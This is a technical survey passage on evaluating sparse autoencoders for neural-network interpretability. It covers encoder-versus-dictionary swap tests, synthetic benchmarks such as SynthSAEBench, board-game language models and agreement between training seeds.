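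On artificial images with known features, Mencattini and colleagues compared spatial and non-spatial versions of four SAE types, with 300 matched comparisons for each type. The spatial versions of TopK and BatchTopK recovered the features better every time, as measured by MCC, and the spatial version of ReLU did so in 86% of cases. All three had worse reconstruction in every comparison. The spatial version of JumpReLU had better reconstruction every time and a higher MCC in 98.7% of cases. The artificial images had the same mixture of smooth and local structure as the model's prior, but weren't drawn from that exact prior.

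On DINOv2, the researchers compared the F1 score of the best latent for each type of object with that of a linear probe. The latents reached 57.5% of the probe's score with TopK and 65.4% with its spatial version. A measure of how consistently codes followed object boundaries also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9, but the loss directly encourages neighbouring codes to agree. The improvement in identifying objects is better evidence because the SAE was trained without object labels.

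The standard SAE's advantage in explained variance was largest for fine detail, growing from 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image to 0.37 for those that change quickly. Losing this detail might be acceptable for finding large objects, but could hide small ones. Mencattini and colleagues cite Lubana and colleagues (2026) for a similar argument about language, where standard SAEs ignore the order of tokens.

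### Structure in the reconstruction error

An SAE's reconstruction error can be evidence of what its dictionary lacks. If the SAE has no latent for a feature, and that feature's direction is orthogonal to the others, the error is the activation's projection onto the missing direction, so a linear function of the activation can predict it exactly. When 12 latents cover a circle, the error instead reverses direction as the position on the circle passes each latent, and the best linear prediction explains only about 2% of it.

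Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used this distinction in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the SAE error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. The part of the error that was not linearly predictable seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable part, and new SAEs trained on it did worse.

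The remaining error still worsened the language model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size. It could come from curved features or from an encoder that selects the wrong latents. The linear part of the error needn't consist of missing features either, since shrinkage and unstructured noise can produce errors that a linear function predicts. To test the encoder's contribution, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a method that searches for a code separately for each activation. This reduced the non-linear error only very slightly, so most of that error didn't come from the encoder's choice of code for that dictionary.

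## Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

A swap test changes one part of a trained SAE, keeps the other part fixed and measures what improves. Engels and colleagues ran one when they replaced an SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had tried the same replacement in 2024 under the name inference-time optimisation. It kept a trained SAE's dictionary, discarded the encoder and searched for each activation's code separately. Such a search can lower the reconstruction error without finding the network's features, so swap tests are most informative on artificial data, where researchers know the true codes.

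### What each swap can show

An SAE can return a wrong code because its encoder uses a good dictionary poorly, or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. Two swaps help separate these causes.

The first test keeps the SAE's dictionary and replaces the encoder with a per-sample solver such as FISTA. If the codes become nearly correct, the dictionary was good enough and the encoder was at fault. If they stay wrong, better inference can't correct them with this dictionary.

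The second test keeps the solver and replaces the SAE's dictionary with the true one. If the codes are now correct, the SAE's dictionary caused the errors. If they are still wrong, the task itself may be impossible, for example because several sparse codes produce the same activation. The test uses the solver rather than the encoder because an encoder's weights only suit the dictionary it was trained with.

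The encoder and the dictionary can both be at fault, and a bad dictionary can then hide the encoder's errors. In small experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, a solver did better than the SAE's encoder when both used the true dictionary, but only about as well when both used the dictionary the SAE had learned.

### Swaps on artificial codes

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran both swaps on a larger scale. Their artificial data had between 50 and 10,000 features, usually with 10 present at a time, at random strengths between 0 and 1. They compressed each code with a random matrix into fewer dimensions, for example from 100 to 47.

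The training data included every feature but left out some combinations. In training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, while in the test data it appeared only with features from the second half. Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored each method's codes by MCC and trained a classifier on those codes to predict whether feature 1 was stronger than ½.

They used FISTA with three dictionaries: the true one, an SAE's, and one learned by sparse coding, which alternated between running FISTA and updating the dictionary. The table gives typical results for sizes at which sparse coding worked. The SAE figures exclude TopK SAEs, which behaved differently.

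| Dictionary | Inference | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
| Learned by sparse coding | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | 0.15–0.4 |

Replacing the encoder barely helped, while replacing the dictionary helped a great deal. Starting FISTA from the encoder's code instead of zero made no difference after 100 rounds, as expected for a convex problem. Rescaling the SAE directions didn't help either, because they had the right lengths but pointed the wrong way.

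The encoders were poor too. When 10 of 5,000 features were present, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents, of which only about one was correct. JumpReLU activated about 300, with one or two correct. TopK activated the right number of latents, but only 3% of them were correct.

A more powerful encoder didn't solve the problem of new combinations. In a small example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a 256-unit hidden layer to the encoder. The larger encoder recovered familiar combinations almost perfectly, but encoded every activation from the new combination as if it came from a familiar one. An encoder's errors therefore depend on its training examples as well as the functions it can compute. FISTA has no trained weights, so with a correct dictionary it handles new combinations as well as familiar ones.

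### Where sparse coding also fails

With the true dictionary, FISTA did well at every size, so the activations contained enough information to recover the codes. But sparse coding did not always find that dictionary. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and with 10,000 features its MCC fell to about 0.3, close to the SAEs' scores.

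Barin-Pacela and colleagues give two different limits on the number of features for which sparse coding succeeds. In their results, it beats a linear probe on new combinations for up to 500 features, with an accuracy of 0.92 versus 0.83, but their conclusion puts the limit at 1,000. They also give the lowest MCC with the true dictionary as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in the other, possibly because the first figure is for familiar combinations and the second for new ones.

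They interpret the decline as evidence that dictionary learning doesn't scale. But they kept the training set at 5,000 activations as the number of features grew, so each feature appeared less often. Each activation contains 10 features, so with n features in total, each appears about 50,000/n times on average.

| Features | Training activations | Appearances per feature | Sparse coding result |
|---|---|---|---|
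| 100 | 100 | 10 | MCC about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | MCC about 0.98 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 100 | more accurate than the linear probe |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 10 | cosine similarity about 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 | MCC about 0.3 |

Sparse coding succeeded when each feature appeared about 100 times and did badly when it appeared 10 times or fewer. A shortage of data could therefore explain much of the failure at large sizes. Training on 500,000 activations with 5,000 features would restore 1,000 appearances per feature and show whether size itself is a problem.

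A lack of training data does not explain the SAEs' low scores. In a test with 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the training set from 100 to 100,000 activations. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Compressing the features into more dimensions raised the SAEs' scores at first, but they levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

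### TopK and the strength of the penalty

TopK SAEs are an exception to the finding that the dictionary is at fault. With 100 features, the directions they learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. In the experiment on data size, TopK's own encoder reached an MCC of at most 0.45, even on familiar combinations, and only about half of the latents it selected were correct. If these runs are comparable, most of TopK's error with 100 features came from its encoder.

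Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that TopK loses its advantage with thousands of features, but a caption in their paper lists TopK's cosine similarity as above 0.9 at every size.

Another possible cause is the weak sparsity penalty, which might explain the wrong directions on its own. The SAEs trained with a penalty of 0.0001, whereas FISTA used 0.1. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activated about 90% of their latents, and many dictionaries fit the activations equally well when codes aren't sparse. TopK, which enforces sparsity directly, learned much better directions even with a one-step encoder.

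Barin-Pacela and colleagues checked the mismatch by running FISTA with penalties from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features, the SAE's encoder reached an MCC of 0.25, FISTA on the SAE's dictionary reached about 0.4 with the best penalty, and FISTA on the true dictionary reached 0.95. Replacing the encoder with FISTA closed about a fifth of the gap. This check changes only the inference after training, so it can't show whether a stronger penalty during training would have produced a better dictionary.

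### Two versions with opposite conclusions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame different parts in different published versions of the paper. In the abstract in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, they attribute the SAEs' failures to amortisation and report that per-sample inference substantially improves performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. In a version for a 2026 workshop, they instead call the failure "a dictionary learning challenge, not an amortisation problem", and the full text gives the same explanation.

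The measurements for ReLU and JumpReLU mostly support the second conclusion. But an appendix to the full text reports that replacing the encoder consistently improved the scores, most of all on new combinations, though the improvement was small compared with the remaining gap. For TopK with 100 features, the first conclusion fits better.

### The comparison on Gemma-2-2B

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared sparse coding with a TopK SAE on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 directions. They trained a classifier on each method's codes for eight text classification tasks, such as classifying news stories by topic, using three random seeds. Average test accuracy was 95.79% for sparse coding, 94.63% for the TopK SAE and 95.62% for a probe on the raw activations.

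Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw-activation probe on six. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, sparse coding scored 92.38%, while an SAE and the probe both scored 92.21%, in line with earlier work that found no advantage for SAE codes.

The result shows that per-sample inference is practical with 16,384 latents. But the two methods differ in both their dictionaries and their inference, so the comparison doesn't explain why the SAE did worse. Running FISTA on the SAE's dictionary would have separated the effect of the dictionary from that of inference. The tasks also don't hold out combinations of concepts, so they don't test the failure that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in artificial data.

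### The case against amortisation

*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) attributes several SAE problems to the shared encoder. Sun, Wang and Hu argue that an encoder has to compromise across all activations, whereas interpretability needs a good code for each one. They tracked absorption, splitting, dead latents and dense latents during training, and found that greater sparsity typically made several of these worse. They then reduced the encoder's role, using semi-amortised and non-amortised inference, and report that the problems became significantly less severe.

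According to Paper Notes' summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, semi-amortised inference starts from the encoder's code and improves it with a few rounds of ISTA, while non-amortised inference ignores the encoder and solves for a non-negative code from scratch. Both use the same dictionary as the ordinary SAE, and Sun and colleagues adjusted the penalty so that a similar share of latents was active. This matters because the absorption rate and the number of dead latents both depend on how sparse the codes are.

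This is the first swap described above, with different measures of success. It is good evidence that the encoder contributes to these problems as researchers usually measure them, but weaker evidence that amortisation is their root cause, since other changes can reduce them too. In *SynthSAEBench*, for example, adapting the auxiliary loss to Matryoshka SAEs reduced their dead latents even though they kept the shared encoder.

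### Locally amortised SAEs

Solving for every code is expensive, so Sun and colleagues propose a compromise called the locally amortised SAE, or LocA-SAE. It divides the latents into groups according to how varied the activations are on which each latent fires. Paper Notes gives the measure as

$$V_j = 1 - \|\mu_j\|_2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average direction of the activations on which latent $j$ is active, after scaling each activation to unit length. If they all point the same way, $V_j$ is 0. If half point along one axis and half along a perpendicular one, the average has length 0.71 and $V_j$ is 0.29.

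Training starts with an ordinary SAE, which supplies these measurements. Each group of latents then gets its own encoder and its own limit on how many latents can be active. The encoders start from the ordinary SAE's weights, and the groups share one dictionary. Further training adjusts the encoders under the new limits.

The measure is meant to identify latents that respond to several unrelated things, but it can also pick out latents that respond to only one. Suppose a feature always occurs with nine others, all ten are equally strong and have perpendicular directions, and the other nine are usually different features in different activations. Each activation then has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the feature's direction, so $V_j$ is about 0.68 even if the latent detects that feature perfectly.

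It is also unclear how much the separate encoders contribute. In an ordinary SAE, each latent already has its own row of encoder weights and its own threshold. If the group encoders are also single linear layers, splitting these rows among several matrices doesn't let them compute anything new. The main change would then be the separate limits, which stop latents in one group from competing with those in another. A researcher could test this by giving an ordinary SAE the same limits and the same amount of extra training.

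### Whether the two results conflict

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that better inference barely improved most SAEs, whereas Sun and colleagues found that it significantly reduced several problems. Both can be right because they measured different things. MCC measures whether latents match known features. Absorption rates and counts of dead latents are calculated from the codes for networks whose true features are unknown, and they can improve even if the dictionary is still wrong.

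Dead latents, which the encoder never activates, are the simplest case. A solver may activate one because its direction happens to help reconstruct some activations. The latent then no longer counts as dead, but its direction is unchanged and may not correspond to any feature.

Absorption can improve in a similar way. In the music and jazz example, suppose the jazz latent has absorbed only part of the music feature and points along $\tfrac12 m + j$. On a jazz token, an encoder might activate only this latent. With a penalty of 0.1, the best code activates both, with the music latent at 0.43 and the jazz latent at 1.05. An absorption test that looks for inactive general latents would find no problem. But the jazz direction still mixes music and jazz, and with the correct dictionary the music latent would be at 0.90.

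Better inference can't correct full absorption, because the sparsity penalty itself favours it. The reductions that Sun and colleagues observed may therefore come from cases where absorption was partial or where the encoder had wrongly set a general latent to zero.

The artificial data can't settle the disagreement over absorption either, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not include nested features.

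### Why a swap can't clear the encoder

Training fits the dictionary to the encoder's codes, so bad inference during training can produce a bad dictionary. Replacing the encoder afterwards doesn't fix the dictionary.

In the earlier example with two perpendicular features, direction 2 tilted about 32 degrees towards feature 1 because each code could have only one active latent. An encoder can cause the same tilt without this limit if it activates only latent 2 when both features are present.

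Even a perfect solver that can use both latents gets the codes wrong with the learned dictionary. When both features are present, it returns strengths of 0.38 and 1.18 instead of 1 and 1. When only feature 2 is present, it returns 0.85 instead of 1 and leaves 28% of the input's squared length unexplained. With the true dictionary, the same solver gets every code right. A swap test would therefore correctly show that the dictionary limits recovery, but the encoder caused the dictionary's error. If the solver had supplied the codes throughout training, the true dictionary would have left no reconstruction error for a tilt in direction 2 to reduce.

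Two experiments suggest that this happens in practice. O'Neill and colleagues found that an SAE with a more powerful encoder learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues continued training the finished dictionaries of SAEs trained on 100 features, using codes from FISTA. For TopK, the MCC on new combinations rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of dictionary updates. The same method started at 0.30 from a random dictionary and needed about 50 rounds to catch up. The ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries also reached the same final score as a random start, in 20 to 50 fewer rounds.

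The data therefore contained enough information to correct the SAE dictionaries. But this experiment doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the continued training also used a different optimisation method and may have used a stronger penalty.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A cleaner test would train several dictionaries that differ only in how their codes are computed. They would all have the same starting directions, penalty and number of dictionary steps, and would train on the same activations in the same order. One would use codes from an ordinary encoder, another would use those codes after a few rounds of ISTA, and a third would use codes from a full solve. The researcher would then score every finished dictionary with the same solver.

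If the solver-trained dictionary were much closer to the true one, the encoder's errors during training would be to blame, even if swapping in a solver after training brought no improvement. If all the dictionaries were equally wrong, the cause would be the objective, the amount of data or the optimisation. Repeating the test with training started from the true dictionary would help distinguish these. If the directions moved away even with a full solver, the objective would be at fault, but if they stayed, the objective would at least allow the right answer and the difficulty would be finding it.

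The artificial data should include both nested features and features that a one-step encoder can't isolate. Absorption should persist in the dictionary trained with the solver, but only the solver, or an encoder in which latents compete, should recover a feature whose direction lies between two others.

A final step would be to hold the best dictionary fixed and train a new encoder to reproduce the solver's codes. If that encoder did nearly as well as the solver, including on new combinations, researchers would need the solver's compute-intensive search only while learning the dictionary.

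## Testing recovery where the true features are known

Researchers can test whether a dictionary is correct only when they already know the right answer. They can generate the activations themselves, use a network trained on a game whose rules define what the network should track, or build a labelled dictionary for a task whose mechanism they understand. Generated activations give the most complete answer, but they are the least like a real network's activations.

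### How to build a synthetic test

1. **Choose the directions.** Draw a unit vector for each feature. Random vectors overlap more when there are fewer dimensions.
2. **Choose the frequencies.** Give each feature a probability of being present. Most designs make a few features common and many rare.
3. **Choose the dependence.** Decide which features tend to occur together, exclude each other or require a more general feature.
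4. **Choose the strengths and noise.** Draw a strength for each feature that is present, and add random noise if the design includes it.
5. **Generate and train.** Add up the directions, weighted by their strengths, and train the method on the resulting activations alone.
6. **Match and score.** Pair latents with features as for the MCC, then score both the directions and the codes.

One way to create correlated features is to draw correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature, and switch a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should be present 10% of the time has a threshold of 1.28. Nested features must be switched on more often than their target rate, because some are then removed. If music is present on 30% of tokens and jazz should be present on 10%, the generator must switch jazz on with probability ⅓ and then remove it wherever music is absent.

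Scoring only the directions can miss a serious fault. Shuffling the decoder columns of a perfect SAE leaves the MCC for directions at 1, because the dictionary still contains every true direction, but each latent now adds the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Scoring the codes with the same pairs reveals the problem, because the latent paired with music fires on something else.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

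Suppose each activation describes an object that is red or blue, a triangle or a square, and small or large, with all eight combinations equally common. The network represents these six features along perpendicular directions, and each has strength 1 when present. An SAE with eight latents could learn one latent for each combination. The direction of the "small red triangle" latent would then be the sum of the three feature directions divided by $\sqrt3$.

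| Measure | One latent per feature | One latent per object |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 1 | 1 |
| L0 | 3 | 1 |
| L1 | 3 | 1.73 |
| MCC for directions | 1 | 0.58 |
| MCC for codes | 1 | 0.38 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.40 |

Each object latent has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, with three of the features and zero with the others, so no pairing can exceed 0.58. The F1 score is low because the "small red triangle" latent fires only on red objects but misses three quarters of them. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but any sparsity penalty is lower for the wrong one.

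### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* applies this method at a larger scale. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. The target frequencies range from 0.05% to 40%. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, and features with the same parent exclude each other. The generator also adds weak random correlations between features, but no separate noise. However, the recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, so the features it can't represent have an effect similar to noise.

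On this data set, a dictionary of random directions could reach an MCC of roughly 0.15 by chance, because a typical feature direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction, but their F1 peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because each probe had its own tuned threshold while a latent counted as active at any value above zero. At higher L0, latents in all the SAEs missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when those features were absent.

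Matching-pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed more of the activation while their MCC and F1 fell. The other SAEs reconstructed less. When directions overlap heavily, a search can nearly always find some latent that fits what remains of the activation, whether or not its feature is present.

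This is a reason not to assume that a more powerful encoder will learn better features. It is weaker evidence about per-sample inference in general, because matching pursuit can't revise an early choice and, in this version, always runs for its full number of steps.

Changing one setting at a time can also isolate the cause of a bias. Stronger correlations between features raised explained variance for most SAEs and slightly lowered F1, as expected if latents were blending correlated features. When feature strengths varied much more, ordinary L1 SAEs had the best MCC, a less expected result for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have no explanation.

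### A simpler test that most SAEs fail

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the correlations and hierarchy. Their data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 present on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each activation leaves training less room to find alternative dictionaries.

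In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6%. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Reconstruction was a poor guide to recovery partly because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. Missing the rarer features therefore has little effect on the average error.

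However, the test is harder than it looks because the data set has only 100 dimensions. Recovering 20 features out of 3,200 takes about 200, according to the compressed-sensing estimate $k\ln(m/k)$, doubled to match the simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. The same estimate for *SynthSAEBench* is about 420, well below its 768 dimensions. Interference in this data set is so strong that over 50 absent features typically have a projection above 1, the median strength of a feature that is present. Accurate codes may therefore be impossible here even with the true dictionary. But TopK's success shows that the directions could still be learned, so the other SAEs' failure to find them wasn't inevitable.

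Korznikov and colleagues also trained the same four types on *SynthSAEBench*. The table gives the fraction of variance explained and the average cosine similarity between true features and their nearest latents.

| SAE type | FVE, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | FVE, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
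| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

BatchTopK with an L0 of 100 explained almost as much variance as TopK with an L0 of 20, but its directions were much less accurate.

Matryoshka SAEs came last here, although they had the best latents in the benchmark's own experiments, which didn't include plain TopK. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because Korznikov and colleagues used their own training settings and didn't require each feature to have a different latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had adjusted the JumpReLU settings for this kind of data and given Matryoshka SAEs a special auxiliary loss. Rankings of SAE types on synthetic data may therefore partly reflect how well researchers tuned each type.

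Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to their simplified data, because they saw no similar advantage on language-model activations. But TopK also leads on the nested, correlated features in the table, so the simplification can't be the whole explanation.

### Language models that play board games

Board games let researchers test recovery against known properties in a network whose features were learned, not designed. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random Othello games. Earlier work had shown that linear probes could read the position of the pieces from the models' activations, and the chess model produced legal moves 99.8% of the time.

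The researchers listed 768 properties for chess of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each type of piece on each square, and 128 properties for Othello. They added a separate list of strategic properties for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth of eight layers, and scored them in two ways.

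**Coverage** finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(i,t;g).$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the list of properties, $i$ is a latent, and a latent counts as active when its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum.

**Board reconstruction** allows several latents to indicate the same property. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues selected every latent whose firing correctly indicated a property at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its latents fired, and compared the predicted boards with the real ones.

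Comparing the two scores can distinguish a split feature from a missing one. If four latents each detect a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never fire without one, the best single latent has an F1 of 0.4, but the four together detect the knight perfectly. A missing feature would lower both scores.

Karvonen and colleagues used these measures to test p-annealing, their method for reducing the problems that an L1 penalty causes. It penalises $\sum_i a_i^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents. On both the new and older measures, it performed about as well as Gated SAEs, which need more computation.

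The known properties in this test are facts about the board, which the network may represent differently. For example, an Othello model might record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. A latent that detects "my disc on this square" perfectly would then be right about "black disc on this square" only half the time, and would score about 0.5. A low score could therefore mean that the SAE failed to find the network's features, or that the researchers' list of properties doesn't match those features. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on researchers' preconceptions.

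### A labelled dictionary as a reference

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a reference from a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of GPT-2 Small that produce this answer.

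Three attributes describe each prompt: the name of the indirect object (Mary), the name of the subject (John) and which name comes first. The labelled dictionary has one direction for each possible value of each attribute. If the attributes vary independently, one can estimate the direction for Mary as indirect object by averaging the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average.

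Makelov and colleagues found that as few as three active directions could approximate an activation well throughout the relevant parts of the network. They could also change any one attribute precisely by replacing a single direction, such as swapping the direction for Mary with the one for Alice. This shows that a sparse and useful dictionary exists for these activations, so the task can't explain why an SAE does much worse.

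The reference is particularly suited to detecting latents that combine attributes. If an SAE had one latent for "Mary, named first" and another for "Mary, named second", changing the order of the names would also require replacing the latent that identifies Mary, so several latents would have to change where the reference needs only one change. But the reference isn't necessarily unique. The network might use finer distinctions than these three attributes, and an SAE that found them would look worse than the reference despite being more accurate.

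### Do results on artificial features carry over?

The main objection to synthetic tests is that researchers choose the true features and how hard they are to recover. They set how many features there are, how much they overlap and how often they occur together. Nobody knows these values for a language model, and the choices can determine the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that tested a method relying on assumed feature frequencies. The method recovered all the features when the assumptions covered the true frequencies, but only 3.9% when they didn't.

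The settings can also change conclusions about other ways of evaluating SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench* and checked whether common tests agreed with their MCC, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. One test, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on biased data and measures how much the bias falls when the latents most associated with it are removed. When the test removed 10 latents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with MCC. When it removed 500, the correlation was −0.64, so SAEs with higher MCC tended to score worse. Even when the test removed only 10, an SAE built from the true directions and codes scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

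When Chanin changed the data, the correlation for removing 10 latents rose to 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and fell to −0.10 when features occurred 1.5 times as often. Each variation used only five trained SAEs, so both figures are rough. The accuracy of classifiers limited to a few latents agreed better with MCC in the original data. But with 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features that it had room to represent, so this score does little to distinguish good SAEs from better ones.

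*SynthSAEBench* answers the objection by presenting synthetic data as a minimum standard. If a method fails on activations constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, whose activations may not have that structure. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations poorly but learn good latents, and supervised probes outperform SAEs.

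This reply works only if the synthetic case is easier, which isn't guaranteed. *SynthSAEBench* satisfies the assumption that features have fixed directions, but not that they are independent, and it gives the SAE too few latents. The simpler data of Korznikov and colleagues fix both problems but pack the features into very few dimensions. Both datasets use random or nearly random directions, whereas training might arrange a network's features to reduce interference between those that often occur together. A real network could then be easier to decompose than the synthetic data.

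Running a solver with the true dictionary, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did, can show that a test is too hard. If the solver succeeds, researchers can compare the training loss of the true dictionary with that of the learned one. A lower loss for the learned dictionary means that the objective favours the wrong features, and a higher loss means that training failed to find a better solution.

The reply also supports only conclusions about failure. Passing shows that a method can recover the kinds of features the benchmark's designers thought to include, which may leave out circular features and others that nobody has described yet. A failure on synthetic data also doesn't identify what goes wrong in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from their results that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that features are linear. Their experiments do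 show that SAEs would have problems even if the hypothesis were true, but they can't show that it is true of language models. A method with a perfect score on the benchmark could still fail on a language model if the model's features aren't fixed directions.

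## Testing features in real networks

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they can only test what should follow if an SAE has found them. Two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. Scores should fall when researchers replace the trained network or part of the SAE with random numbers. The latents should help people predict or change what the network does. Failing a test is informative, but an SAE with the wrong features can still pass.

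### Agreement between random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

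They paired the latents one to one by cosine similarity, as for the MCC, once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

With seven more seeds, for a total of nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched, so some latents must reappear in most runs and others in almost none.

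An unmatched latent can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where the latent fires. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Anyone who trains a single SAE will miss interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

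*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. Random directions would almost never match this closely. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did.

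| SAE type | Average active latents | FVE | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

The unstable latents were less important to the model's performance. On average, they fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their explanations were more often about fragments of words. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

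### Why runs disagree

Runs can produce different features because several dictionaries fit the data equally well. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle in a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active latents, and the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees can do so too. Each direction then has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so there are no matches at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets of directions span the same plane.

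Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that many unstable latents are like the directions in this plane. In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions they spanned in one run closely matched those in another.

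This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the unstable latents filled about 60% of the 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size contains, on average, about 60% of a direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is expected by chance. Activations also vary most along the same directions in every run, which could make the unstable latents overlap more. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

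Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the disagreement to training runs stopping at different local optima. If they are right, an optimiser that reached the lowest possible loss would remove the disagreement, whereas no optimiser could do so if different dictionaries had the same lowest loss. Their finding that longer training increases agreement fits their explanation.

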